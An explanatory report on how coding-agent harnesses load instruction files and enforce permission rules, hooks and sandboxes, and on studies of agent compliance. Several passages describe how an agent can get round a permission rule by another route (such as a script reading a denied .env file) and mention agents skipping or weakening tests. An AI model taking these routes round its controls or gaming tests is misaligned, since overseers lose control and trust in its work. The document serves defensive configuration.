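# Developers' Rules for Coding Agents Compared with Formal AI Standards

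## Coding agents and the two kinds of rules written for them

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits code, runs commands and completes software tasks with little step-by-step direction. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Developers who use these agents have begun to publish rules for them, including instruction files stored with the code, settings that block certain commands, and policies on whether a project accepts AI-written contributions. Standards bodies and AI companies publish another kind of rule, about how an organisation should manage AI or what a company will do before it releases a dangerous model. Both kinds can apply to the same piece of work. A bank may be certified for its management of AI while one of its programmers uses an agent to edit payments code, and it is not obvious that the certification affects what the agent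 does.

### How a coding agent works

The language model inside a coding agent only produces text, so a second program, the harness, opens files and runs tests for it. The harness sends the model the task and a list of available tools, checks the reply for a tool request, runs the requested tool and sends back the output. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), a guide for researchers, similarly defines an agent as a language model that runs in a loop towards a goal and has tools to act on its surroundings. The loop is simple enough that *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) shows a research prototype's complete loop in a single code listing.

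*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version in more detail. Before the first request, Codex assembles a prompt that includes a description of what the agent may touch, the instructions collected from the user's side, the current folder and, at the end, the user's message. The model replies with either a final message, which ends the loop, or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. Codex runs the tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

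All of this text has to fit in the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. When the window fills, the harness replaces the older conversation with a summary, and Anthropic's *Agent loop* warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. This is one reason to put standing rules in an instruction file, a text file in the project such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Claude Code resends the contents of CLAUDE.md with every request.

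A developer can therefore write a rule as text for the model, which may or may not act on it, or as a setting in the harness, which is ordinary software and applies the setting whatever the model produces. Between the model's request and the tool's execution, the harness can check permissions, apply policy rules, validate the command's arguments, or pause for human approval (*Code as Agent Harness*, 2026). Checking an action when it is attempted, and stopping it if a rule forbids it, is called runtime enforcement.

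Most of this enforcement relies on three mechanisms. A permission rule is a setting that determines whether the harness allows, denies or asks about an action before it runs. A hook is a developer's own script that the harness runs at a set moment, such as before each command. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach, but it may not cover every tool. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex covers the command-line tool that Codex supplies, while tools from outside providers have to enforce their own limits.

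### One bug fix, from issue to merge

Suppose a user of an open-source web application reports that logging in fails. The report becomes an issue in the project's repository, the folder that holds the code and its version history. A volunteer decides to fix it with Claude Code. Some projects have a contribution policy on whether and how contributors may use AI, and this rule applies even before the volunteer starts the agent. If the policy bans AI-written code, the project won't accept a fix written by Claude Code.

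The volunteer opens the repository and types a request. The harness loads the instruction file into the model's context. The file contains the project's rules, perhaps including which tests to run before committing a change. These rules can first affect the agent at this point, and only as text that the model reads.

Anthropic gives the example of a request to fix the failing tests for a file named auth.ts. In the first turn, the model asks to run the test suite, and three tests fail. In the second, it asks to read the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In the fourth, it reports the fix without calling a tool, which ends the loop.

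Each of those calls went through the harness, where a rule can act a second time. How much the volunteer sees depends on the permission mode. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists a manual mode, in which the harness asks before every file edit and shell command, and a mode that allows edits but still asks about most other commands. In recent versions, interactive sessions normally start in "auto" mode, where a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the ones it rates as risky. A permission rule or a hook can also refuse a call. The model then receives a rejection message instead of the output and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it cannot proceed. Because the model can keep working on the task after a refusal, a rule that covers only one of several ways to do the same damage may not prevent it.

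The volunteer now submits the fix as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers have the authority to accept or reject. Automated tests run on the project's servers, a practice called continuous integration (CI). A branch protection rule on the hosting platform can block the merge until those tests pass and a reviewer has approved the change. A maintainer then reads the change and merges it, asks for revisions or closes the pull request. These checks would catch or miss the same mistake whether an agent or a person wrote the code.

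If the volunteer had worked for the bank, an auditor might also pick this change from a sample months later and ask who approved it and under which policy. The auditor would not have seen the commands run and would have to rely on the records they left. The repository holds the change and the review discussion. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the developer's own machine. That file helps the auditor only if the bank collects and keeps it.

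These points differ in what they can still prevent. Review can stop a bad patch, and Claude Code takes snapshots of files so that the user can reverse an edit. Anthropic cautions that these snapshots don't cover actions on remote systems, such as databases and live deployments. If an agent deletes a production database while fixing the login bug, the maintainer's review of the fix and the audit both come too late. Only a check before the command, or keeping the agent from having access to the database, could have prevented the deletion.

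### Three different things called formal standards

AGENTS.md is best described as a convention, a practice that people follow because it is convenient and because others follow it. According to the format's own site, the file is ordinary Markdown (plain text with light formatting) and has no required fields. Nobody checks conformity. Its promoters often call it a standard, which is accurate in the sense of a widely shared format but misleading if readers expect a formal standard that auditors can check against.

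On the other side, "formal AI standards" is a loose label for three kinds of document.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework sets out outcomes that an organisation may work towards, in whole or in part, and NIST does not certify those that do. It carries weight because NIST is a government agency, but it is voluntary guidance, not regulation.

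ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is a certifiable standard published by two international standards organisations. It states requirements that an independent auditor can check. The auditor examines an organisation's management system, which is the set of policies, roles, reviews and records it uses to steer one area of its work, in this case AI. A control in such a system is a measure the organisation adopts to reduce a risk, with an owner and evidence that it operates. The certificate belongs to the organisation and does not certify a model or the agent that fixed the login bug.

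The third kind is a company commitment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a frontier safety framework, promising to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to add safeguards at set thresholds. Each company writes and interprets its own commitment and can revise it. A company that breaks its commitment faces outside consequences only where a law or contract imposes them.

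ISO/IEC 42001 is the only one of the three that is a standard in the strict sense. A finding about one of them, for example that a company weakened its own thresholds, is weak evidence about the other two.

### How AGENTS.md moved to a foundation

The developers' side has its own institutions, and AGENTS.md is the clearest example. In early 2025 each harness looked for its own rules file. To read other agents' rules, a coding agent named Amp had to look for six different file names, among them CLAUDE.md and a file for GitHub's Copilot. Amp's *AGENT.md* proposed a single shared name so that the number of names would stop growing. OpenAI then picked almost the same name, in the plural, for Codex. According to Amp's *From AGENT.md to AGENTS.md*, Amp preferred having one standard to keeping its own, and agreed to switch if OpenAI could obtain the matching web domain, which it did.

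OpenAI released the AGENTS.md format in August 2025. According to OpenAI (2025), it began as an internal solution because Codex needed a predictable place to find a project's coding conventions, build steps and testing requirements. On 9 December 2025, the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the Linux kernel and many other open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body to look after the format. The announcement (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025) named three founding contributions: AGENTS.md from OpenAI, the Model Context Protocol (a way to connect models to tools and data) from Anthropic, and the agent framework goose from the payments company Block. One reason OpenAI gave for donating AGENTS.md was that no single company should control the format as its use grew.

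Griffiths (2026), writing in *Measuring AGENTS.md* on the foundation's own site, argues that "bottom-up" still describes the format because no vendor forced it on anyone and no committee voted it in. Competing toolmakers adopted a rival's file because it was useful. At the time of that article, Anthropic's Claude Code read only CLAUDE.md directly, but it now reads AGENTS.md by default in projects that have no CLAUDE.md.

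The foundation's governance, however, is organized around member companies. Its eight Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Agentic AI Foundation's membership page lists the price of that level as $350,000, or $370,000 for a company new to the Linux Foundation, and limits it to eight members, so no places are left. Each Platinum member is guaranteed a seat on the governing board. Nalley (2026), who chairs the board and works for Amazon Web Services, reports in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that the technical committee, which reviews proposals for new projects, also has one representative from each of the eight. Smaller companies can join working groups, and anyone can watch the technical committee's meetings, but none of the membership levels is meant for an individual maintainer.

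By October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which looks after the developers' convention, counted 305 member organisations. NIST, the agency behind one of the formal frameworks, had just joined as an associate, a level without a vote. At the foundation's conference that month, its chief technology officer, Manik Surtani, argued that "a protocol owned by one vendor is private property", as Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported in *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects*. Shared control by eight companies addresses that worry better than control by one, but the eight are large companies, and most of them sell agents or the computing services that agents run on.

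How much this matters depends on how much there is to control. The AGENTS.md format sets only a file name, a location, and the principle that the file nearest to the code takes precedence. Each project writes its own content, so two AGENTS.md files may have no rules in common. When the maintainers of a toolkit for Google's Dart language adopted the format, they renamed their existing AI_RULES.md to AGENTS.md without changing a line of it, as recorded in Dart's *Use the standard AGENTS.md file for AI rules*.

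"Bottom-up" is therefore a fair description of the rules inside the files but not of the format's governance. Each toolmaker also decides how the file reaches its model, which the foundation does not control. For example, Griffiths notes that Codex by default cuts off instructions beyond 32 kibibytes. If a project's instructions are very long, the model may never receive the rules at the end.

### Five questions to ask of any rule

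A line in AGENTS.md and a clause in ISO/IEC 42001 differ in so many ways that a comparison needs fixed points. Five questions serve for every kind of rule described above:

- Who writes it? A maintainer, an employer, the company that makes the harness, a standards committee and a government agency are all possible answers.
- Whom does it bind? An instruction file addresses the model, but a model cannot owe anyone anything. If a duty exists, it falls on the contributor or the employer.
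- What does it govern? It may be a single command, a proposed change, a released model or the way an organisation runs itself.
- What happens on a breach? Possible answers run from nothing at all, through a blocked command or a rejected pull request, to the loss of a certificate.
- What record does it leave? Someone who was not there may later need to establish whether people and agents kept to the rule.

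The fourth question often separates rules that otherwise look alike. Anthropic lets employers set rules on every developer's machine through either an organisation-wide CLAUDE.md file or managed settings. A security team that wants to keep agents away from a folder of customer data can write an instruction in CLAUDE.md or list the folder as a denied path in the settings. Either way, the rule has the same author, applies to the same people and covers the same subject. The harness does nothing if the model disregards the written instruction, and the instruction never loads if a developer starts a session with instruction files switched off. If the settings deny the path, the harness refuses the model's requests to open files in the folder. Anthropic therefore recommends CLAUDE.md for guidance and managed settings for enforcement.

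## Instruction files and whether agents follow them

An instruction in AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md is text for the model to interpret. Anthropic calls the contents of CLAUDE.md "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance, especially with vague or conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Customization* advises Codex users to back up the conventions in AGENTS.md with linters (programs that check code against rules) and pre-commit hooks (scripts that run before a change enters the project's history).

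An instruction can fail because it never reaches the model or because the model doesn't follow it. Vendors document how their agents load instruction files, so a developer can check whether the model received the text. Compliance is harder to establish, and the studies that measure it directly are recent.

### How the text reaches the model

According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex starts at the project's top folder and walks down to the current folder. In each folder, it looks for AGENTS.override.md, then AGENTS.md, then any other file names the developer has configured, and it takes at most one file. It joins these files from the top folder down. OpenAI states that files nearer to the current folder override earlier guidance because they appear later in the prompt.

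A rule that overrides another in this sense only comes later in the text. The harness doesn't remove the earlier rule, so the model receives both and has to work out which one applies. Claude Code joins files in a similar order, with the employer's organisation-wide file first, then the developer's personal file, then the project's file. But Anthropic makes a weaker claim about the result, saying that Claude may follow either rule if a personal rule and a project rule conflict. Since both harnesses leave the conflict to the model, maintainers would do well to assume that either rule may be followed in both.

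Codex adds instruction files starting from the top folder and stops once their combined size reaches 32 kibibytes. A long general file can therefore keep Codex from loading the files nearest to the code, whose rules should take precedence.

Claude Code can also miss instructions. At launch it reads in full the CLAUDE.md files in the current folder and the folders above it, but skips any file larger than 4 mebibytes. It reads a subfolder's file only when the model opens or edits something in that subfolder, and if that file is very long, the model at first receives only the beginning. After Claude Code summarises a long conversation, it rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, but a subfolder's instructions return only when the model next works there.

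A developer's private notes can also keep a project's rules from loading. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if there is no CLAUDE.md, and it treats CLAUDE.local.md, a file for one developer's unshared preferences, as a CLAUDE.md for this purpose. Suppose a project keeps its rules in AGENTS.md, and the volunteer who fixes the login bug has a CLAUDE.local.md with a line about how to format explanations. The project's rules won't load for that volunteer unless the volunteer changes a setting, and the maintainers would see nothing unusual in the pull request.

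Developers can set up a hook that logs which instruction files Claude Code loads, when and why. The repository keeps every version of the file, so an auditor can look up which rules the project had on a given day, but without such a log the auditor cannot tell whether the model received them.

### What projects write in the files

The broadest evidence on what instruction files contain comes from *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026), a census of popular public repositories on GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform. It covered all 22,854 repositories that GitHub's search returned on 16 October 2026 with at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), a change in the previous 90 days and one of thirteen main programming languages. Of these, 6,006 (26.3%) had an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md in the top folder.

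Adoption of instruction files rises with popularity, from 23.2% of repositories with 1,000 to 5,000 stars to 59.6% of the 89 with more than 100,000. It also varies by language, with 40.8% of TypeScript projects having a file but only 13.0% of C projects. Of the 2,388 repositories with both CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md points to AGENTS.md in 1,540, while AGENTS.md points to CLAUDE.md in only 182.

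Zarzycki used one language model to split the files into 341,852 statements and a stronger one to label a sample. The main estimates come from this sample. The median project has 818 words of instructions. On average, about half of a project's statements are rules, and the rest describe the project or point to commands and documents. Among projects with instruction files, 74.4% have rules on code conventions, 72.6% on building and delivering the software, 67.3% on how the agent should work, and 60.2% on testing.

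Projects agree on broad topics but not on particular requirements. The most common requirement, that the agent verify its work before declaring it done, appears in just under half of the projects. Some of the rarer rules seem intended to prevent known habits of coding agents. For example, 4.9% of the files with rules on writing tests forbid skipping, deleting or weakening tests.

Zarzycki found that 74.0% of directives, which range from strict orders to permissions, have no stated reason. Only 10.8% of projects cite an incident or other evidence for any of their rules. Missing explanations make the files hard to maintain, because a later maintainer cannot tell from the text whether a rule is still needed.

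Projects also disagree about whether to disclose an agent's contribution. Of the files with rules on commit messages (the notes that accompany each saved change), 7.4% forbid crediting the AI and 3.5% require it. For pull request descriptions, more require disclosure of AI use (5.7%) than forbid it (1.9%), mostly in different projects. The Claude Code harness adds its own guidance on commits and pull requests, which can conflict with a project's written rules. Anthropic therefore advises projects with their own rules to switch that guidance off and set the attribution text in the settings.

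It is not always clear who wrote an instruction file, and a maintainer, a model and a framework company may all have contributed to the same one. In the census, 15.8% of projects had instructions with the signature of a command that generates a first draft, such as Claude Code's /init. In another 44 cases, the development server of Next.js, a web framework, had inserted a warning that the framework may differ from what the model learned in training. Wholesale copying looks rare in this population. 1.0% of projects had a file nearly identical to another owner's, and 81.8% had edited their instructions after creating them.

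#### How far to trust the topic figures

Counting instruction files is simple, but working out what they cover depends on how their statements are labelled, and Zarzycki's own check gives reason for caution about those labels. The two stronger models agreed closely with each other. When Zarzycki labelled 60 statements without seeing the models' answers, he and the models agreed on whether a statement was a rule or a description in 82–83% of cases, excluding references to commands and documents, but on the broad subject area in only 43–50%. A check of 60 statements by one reviewer cannot show who was right, but it does mean that another reader could arrive at quite different topic percentages. The blind check did not cover whether a rule gives a reason, so the 74.0% figure rests on the models' labels alone.

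Security content was less common in an earlier study, *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025). It examined 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories and found security content in 14.8% of the files and test procedures in 75.9%. It concluded that developers use the files to make agents functional and provide few guardrails. Zarzycki applied the same categories to the 2026 census and got a corrected estimate of 28% for security, with a range of 22% to 33%.

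The two studies' samples are too different to treat this as progress. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues started from repositories where agents had already contributed code and accepted any with at least five stars, so their sample includes many small projects. They also counted GitHub Copilot's instruction files. Zarzycki covered popular projects more than a year later, whether or not they used agents, and left Copilot's files out of the content analysis. Both studies support the weaker conclusion that most instruction files contain nothing about security.

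Some instructions concern values more than procedures. Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026) study these in *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*, which Zarzycki lists among existing attempts to classify agent rules. Such instructions are likely to be the hardest to check. For example, an instruction to treat users fairly doesn't include a command to run or a file to inspect.

### Compliance in real projects

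*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt so far to find out whether agents follow these files in ordinary use. The study matched each version of the instruction files it took from the *Agent READMEs* collection to the commits that agents made while that version was in force. This gave 621 distinct versions and 6,541 agent commits in 268 repositories.

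The commits come from GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Voria and colleagues drew them from AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests that stops at 1 August 2025 (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026, *AIDev*). An earlier paper on the dataset, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), gives starting dates of 1 January 2025 for Copilot and 24 February 2025 for Claude Code. The results therefore describe models from the first seven months of 2025, which their makers have since replaced several times.

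Most instructions dropped out before Voria and colleagues could measure anything:

| Stage | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| Candidate instructions extracted from the files | 14,902 |
| Stated directly in the text | 10,324 |
| Also describing a concrete action | 8,726 |
| Also checkable from the files an agent changes | 6,552 |
| With an accepted checking script | 4,123 |
| With at least one relevant commit | 2,053 |

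A small language model extracted the instructions and made the first three cuts. The requirement that an instruction be checkable removed many rules about process. For example, "Run the linter" is clear and concrete, but the finished files don't show whether the agent ran it.

For each of the 6,552 checkable instructions, a second model wrote ten candidate scripts to check whether a commit followed the instruction. It also invented ten pairs of commits, with one commit in each pair following the instruction and the other breaking it. Voria and colleagues accepted a script if it classified at least two pairs correctly and if another, independently written script agreed with it on enough of the pairs. They then ran each accepted script on the real commits that changed the relevant type of file. For half of the instructions with an accepted script, there were no such commits.

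For each of the 2,053 instructions that remained, the compliance rate is the share of relevant commits that complied. The mean was 59.8%, but few instructions were near it. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every commit checked, 37.3% in none, and the other 8.3% in some. This split matters more to a maintainer than the average. Because agents tended to follow an instruction either always or never, a quick check of three or four rules may miss every rule that has no effect. The same check would give a fair idea of the rest if agents followed most rules most of the time.

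Part of the pattern comes from small samples. The median instruction had only three relevant commits, and about a quarter had exactly one, so they could only score 0% or 100%. When Voria and colleagues repeated the analysis using only instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other.

That check does not deal with errors in the scripts, however. When one of the researchers inspected 94 accepted scripts by hand, only 67 implemented their instruction correctly. The most common fault was to treat an example from the file, such as a particular file name, as a requirement, which is likely to make a script report a violation in commit after commit. Many other scripts report compliance whenever they find no violation, even on commits that have nothing to do with the rule. Both errors push an instruction's compliance rate towards 0% or 100% however many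 commits there are, so the scripts, rather than the agents, may cause some of the all-or-nothing pattern. Voria and colleagues could not say whether the errors raise or lower the average.

There was also no comparison with agents that lacked the instruction. If a file specifies a naming style that is standard in the language, a commit that uses it counts as compliance, even though the agent would probably have used that style anyway.

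Most differences in compliance between groups of instructions were too uncertain to rely on. Agents did comply with rules on implementation details more often than with rules on testing (63.6% against 49.2% on average), and this difference held up under every check. Copilot's commits also complied more often than Claude Code's (66.0% against 52.2%). That difference held up too, but the two agents worked under files with different instructions, so it does not show which agent is better at following them.

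### Experiments on length, order and wording

An experiment can show whether an instruction file causes an agent's behaviour if the file includes a rule that no agent would follow by chance. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to begin every function (a named block of code) it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". In sessions without an instruction file, none of 1,669 functions had the comment. With the rule at the top of a 250-line file, 67.7% did. The file therefore affected the agent's behaviour, but the agent did not follow even this trivial rule consistently.

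McMillan ran 1,650 sessions to test common advice about how to arrange an instruction file. Length made no detectable difference, with compliance at 60.0% for a 25-line file and 64.0% for a 500-line file. Compliance was 67.7% with the rule at the top of the file and 61.8% with it at the bottom, a difference that was not statistically significant. Spreading the instructions over several files had no clear effect either. Adding a second file that forbade the comments the rule required left compliance almost unchanged, at 64.1% with the contradiction and 63.7% without it.

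Some of these null results are stronger than others. The analysis found positive evidence that length and contradiction had no effect within the range tested. For the rule's position and the number of files, it ruled out only differences larger than about six percentage points.

This result seems to conflict with Anthropic's guidance, which recommends fewer than 200 lines per file because longer files reduce adherence. McMillan's result does not refute that guidance, because the extra lines in the experiment were filler on typical topics and the rule was very simple, whereas a real 500-line file may contain dozens of demanding rules that compete for the agent's attention. Still, shortening a file is not a dependable way to make an agent obey a particular line in it.

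The task affected compliance more than the arrangement of the instruction file did. The compliance rate was 71.3% when the agent built a new analytics page and 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session, with the odds dropping by about 5.6% on average for each further function. The decline was steep in one task and absent overall in another. McMillan noticed it only during the analysis and asks for a replication. If it is replicated, a reviewer who checks only the first file of a long change will overestimate compliance.

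Wording has a larger effect than layout, at least on some models. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, used a similar marker comment and added it to the real instruction files of 86 programming tasks from ten repositories. They phrased the rule in four ways:

- as a direct order: add the comment to every function you add or modify
- as the same order with a reason, namely that an audit system uses the marker
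- as a condition: if you add or modify a function, add the comment
- as a prohibition: never add or modify a function without the comment.

A session counted as compliant only if every function in it had the marker, which is a stricter test than McMillan's. The table gives the percentage of compliant sessions.

| Harness and model | Order | Order with reason | Condition | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
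| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 17.3 |
| qwen-code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| qwen-code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

In the three combinations where wording mattered, agents followed the conditional version less often than the direct order, whether or not the order came with a reason. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a condition is easier to overlook because the agent first has to judge whether it applies. Giving a reason made no difference for Opus 5, lowered compliance for Sonnet 5 and raised it for gpt-oss-120b. So the many unexplained rules in Zarzycki's census may be a problem for the people who maintain the files, but there is no general evidence that explaining the rules would make agents follow them more often.

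The differences between the rows are larger than most of the differences within them. Contributors to one project may use different agents, and a rule that works in most sessions with one agent may have almost no effect with another. Tsuchida and colleagues cannot say whether the very low rates in the last two rows come from the models, the harness or the combination. They also tested only one sentence for each style, so the poor result for the prohibition may reflect its rather convoluted wording and does not show that agents ignore the word "never".

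Where the harness puts the text may matter too. Claude Code sends CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, the block of standing instructions at the start of the model's input. Developers can add text to the system prompt itself with a launch option, but they have to include the option at every launch, so it suits automated scripts better than everyday work. Neither McMillan nor Tsuchida and colleagues compared the two placements.

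### Whether the files improve the work

An agent can add "@tracked" to every function, as its file instructs, without improving the software. Whether instruction files help agents do their job is therefore a separate question from whether agents follow them, and the results so far are mixed.

Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on real programming issues with and without instruction files. According to Voria and colleagues, agents solved slightly fewer issues with files written by a language model and slightly more with files written by developers, at about 20% higher cost. Voria and colleagues also report that, in a study by Lulla and colleagues (2026), agents with an AGENTS.md file finished in 28.6% less time and used 16.6% fewer tokens, the units of text by which vendors charge. Zarzycki cites both studies, together with an experiment by Khatri (2026) on two agents, as evidence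 that the effects on success and cost are mixed.

These findings are compatible if a file's effect depends on its instructions. A file that gives the correct test command saves the agent a search, while one that requires extra checks adds work and cost, even when the agent does exactly what the maintainers wanted. Consistent with this, Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used tools far more often when the file named them. The agents were responding to the files, but this did little to improve their success rate.

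The benefit may also not come from the content of the rules. Zarzycki reports that Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that prohibitions helped agents, but that random rules helped as much as carefully chosen ones. If that result holds, a team that gets better work from its agents after writing an instruction file can't infer that its particular rules were responsible.

The comparison between model-written and developer-written files is hard to apply because many real files belong to neither group. About a third of the projects in Zarzycki's census showed some trace of a generator, a tool, shared text or an AI-marked first version, and most projects later edit the file they started with.

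Partial compliance is not a serious problem for rules about style or project layout. If the agent ignores the preferred naming scheme in one change out of three, a linter or a reviewer can catch it, and the file has still saved some corrections. Partial compliance is worth much less when a single violation is enough to cause the harm a rule is meant to prevent.

### The hard case: "never commit secrets"

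"Never commit secrets" (passwords, access keys and similar credentials) is a natural rule for an instruction file because it is short, has an obvious purpose and applies to every project. We can learn very little from the evidence above about how well it works.

Tsuchida and colleagues compare their marker comment to a rule against committing credentials, because both apply to every change in a session. The resemblance is limited, because the agent must add the marker each time it writes a function but only has to refrain from committing a secret on the few occasions when one is at hand. Researchers therefore see many successes and failures with the marker, but few chances for the agent to break the rule on secrets. An agent could often forget the marker and never expose a key, or rarely forget it and still expose one.

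The same difficulty affects measurement in real projects. Most commits contain no secret, whoever wrote them, so a checking script would report almost perfect compliance even if the instruction had no effect. Voria and colleagues could evaluate only 18 security instructions of any kind, too few to draw conclusions about this one.

Even a high compliance rate can still leave a large risk of a leak. If an agent has 100 independent opportunities to commit a key, and has a 99% chance of following the rule each time, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. In a public repository, anyone can copy the key as soon as the commit is online. Deleting it in a later commit does not help, because the repository's history keeps the earlier version. The owner has to cancel the key and issue a new one.

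The rule may also never load, as with the volunteer whose private notes load instead of AGENTS.md. The resulting commit wouldn't show whether the agent ignored the rule or never received it.

Anthropic advises writing a hook for anything that must run at a set point, such as before every commit. A hook could search the change for text that looks like a key and stop the commit if it finds any, regardless of the instructions the model received. It would miss a secret in a form that its script doesn't recognise. The written instruction is still useful, particularly if it tells the agent where the project keeps its credentials and how to load them, so that the agent has less reason to put a key in the code.

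## Permission files and what they can block

Unlike an instruction, a permission rule works whether or not the model has read it. If a project's rules block `git push`, the harness refuses to run the command. In Claude Code, a rule is a tool's name, usually with a pattern in brackets, and it goes in the allow, ask or deny list. `Bash(git push *)` matches shell commands that begin with "git push", because Bash is the tool that runs shell commands and the asterisk stands for any text. A project can keep its rules in the repository's `.claude/settings.json` file, so every contributor who uses Claude Code gets them.

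### Rules, sandboxes and hooks

Many projects keep passwords and access keys in a file named `.env`. If the deny list contains `Read(.env)`, Claude Code does not open the file for the model or run shell commands that it recognises as reading the file, such as `cat .env`. Anthropic warns that the rule does not cover a Python script that opens the file itself. The command that starts such a script does not have to mention `.env`.

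A sandbox does cover the script, because the operating system applies the sandbox's limits to shell commands and any programs they start, whatever the text of the command. But it doesn't restrict Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files, which run inside the harness. Guidance from the University of Vermont describes shell commands and these tools as two ways to reach the same files, so a measure covering one may leave the other open. Claude Code partly addresses this by adding the file paths in permission rules to the sandbox's limits.

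A hook is the most flexible of the three, because its script can apply any test the developer can program. For example, the script can check which branch the agent is on and then refuse the action, force a prompt or skip the prompt. A hook can tighten the rules but not loosen them, because, according to Anthropic, Claude Code still checks the deny and ask rules after a hook returns "allow".

Soldani (2026) writes in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that the most common cause of losing control of an agent is confusing instructions, permission rules, sandboxes and operating-system isolation with one another.

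### How Claude Code reaches a decision

Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches, even if a later one is more specific. Suppose a team denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers every command to Amazon's cloud service, and allows `Bash(aws s3 ls)`, which only lists stored files. Claude Code still refuses the listing, because an allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule. For file paths, the deny list itself can contain limited exceptions. For example, `Read(*.env)` followed by `Read(!sample.env)` blocks every `.env` file except the sample.

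If the model joins several commands into one line, Claude Code checks each command. It blocks the whole line if any command is denied, and runs the line without prompting the user only if every command is allowed.

Permission rules can come from five places, listed here from highest priority to lowest: the managed settings that an administrator installs, options typed when starting a session, a developer's local settings for one project, the project's shared settings, and the developer's personal settings for all projects. For most settings, the highest-priority source overrides the others, but Anthropic explains that Claude Code merges permission rules from all five. It checks the merged deny rules first, so a denial at any level overrides permission at any other. The bank's administrator can deny publishing on every machine, and a developer can personally deny something that the project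 allows. Administrators can also make Claude Code ignore all permission rules except the managed ones.

A repository's allow rules take effect only after the developer confirms that they trust the folder. Without that step, a stranger's repository could grant the agent permissions on the developer's machine. Deny and ask rules only restrict the agent, so they apply immediately.

Deny rules hold in every permission mode, but some "mods" can approve actions that a deny rule blocks. Mods are add-ons that developers can install, and their code runs inside Claude Code. By default, mods cannot override deny rules on a machine with managed settings or in a session with a Team or Enterprise login. A volunteer working on a personal account may have neither of these protections.

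Most actions match no rule at all, and the permission mode then decides what happens. Anthropic documents six modes:

| Mode | What usually happens when no rule matches |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading is free, and Claude Code asks about most edits, commands and network requests |
| Accept edits | Edits and common file commands run inside the working folder, and most other commands prompt |
| Plan | The agent may explore but cannot edit source files until the user approves its plan |
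| Auto | Reading and edits inside the working folder are free, and a classifier reviews nearly everything else |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses anything that would prompt in Manual mode |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything runs |

Auto mode, now the usual starting mode, began as a research preview that developers had to switch on, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. For developers who have never opened a settings file, a second model now handles most of the permission prompts that a person used to answer. Since version 2.1.302, unattended runs, such as those in an automated test pipeline, instead start in Manual mode unless someone sets another, and Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval, because nobody is there to give it.

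#### The same lists in another harness

Docker, the software container company, documents a similar system for its own agents. Docker's *Permissions* gives the order as deny, then allow, then ask, and the session's "safety mode" determines what happens to a call that matches no pattern. The order matters when two rules overlap. If a team allows all git commands but wants a prompt before each push, Claude Code asks about the push. Under Docker's order, the allow rule matches first and the push goes ahead without a prompt.

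Teaching slides from UT Austin distinguish what an agent can access from when it must ask for approval. Codex has a separate setting for each, `sandbox_mode` and `approval_policy`, whereas Claude Code's permission rules cover both, and its sandbox adds a firmer limit on what shell commands can access.

A team that changes harness can therefore keep its AGENTS.md but has to rewrite its permission rules and test them again. If it just copies the three lists across, the new harness could, without warning, allow an action that the old one would have asked the user to approve.

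### One settings file and four attempted actions

Suppose the web application with the login bug has these rules in its settings file:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "deny": ["Read(.env)", "Bash(npm publish *)"]
  }
}
```

The last rule concerns `npm publish`, which uploads a package to the registry from which other developers install it. The maintainers wrote it because their CLAUDE.md contains an instruction quoted by Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*: "run npm publish only when cutting a release". During the session, the agent attempts four actions:

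| Attempted action | First matching rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Run `npm test` | allow | The tests run without a prompt |
| Run `git push origin fix-login` | ask | Claude Code prompts the user, even in auto mode |
| Open `.env` with the file-reading tool | deny | Claude Code refuses |
| Run `npm publish` | deny | Claude Code refuses |

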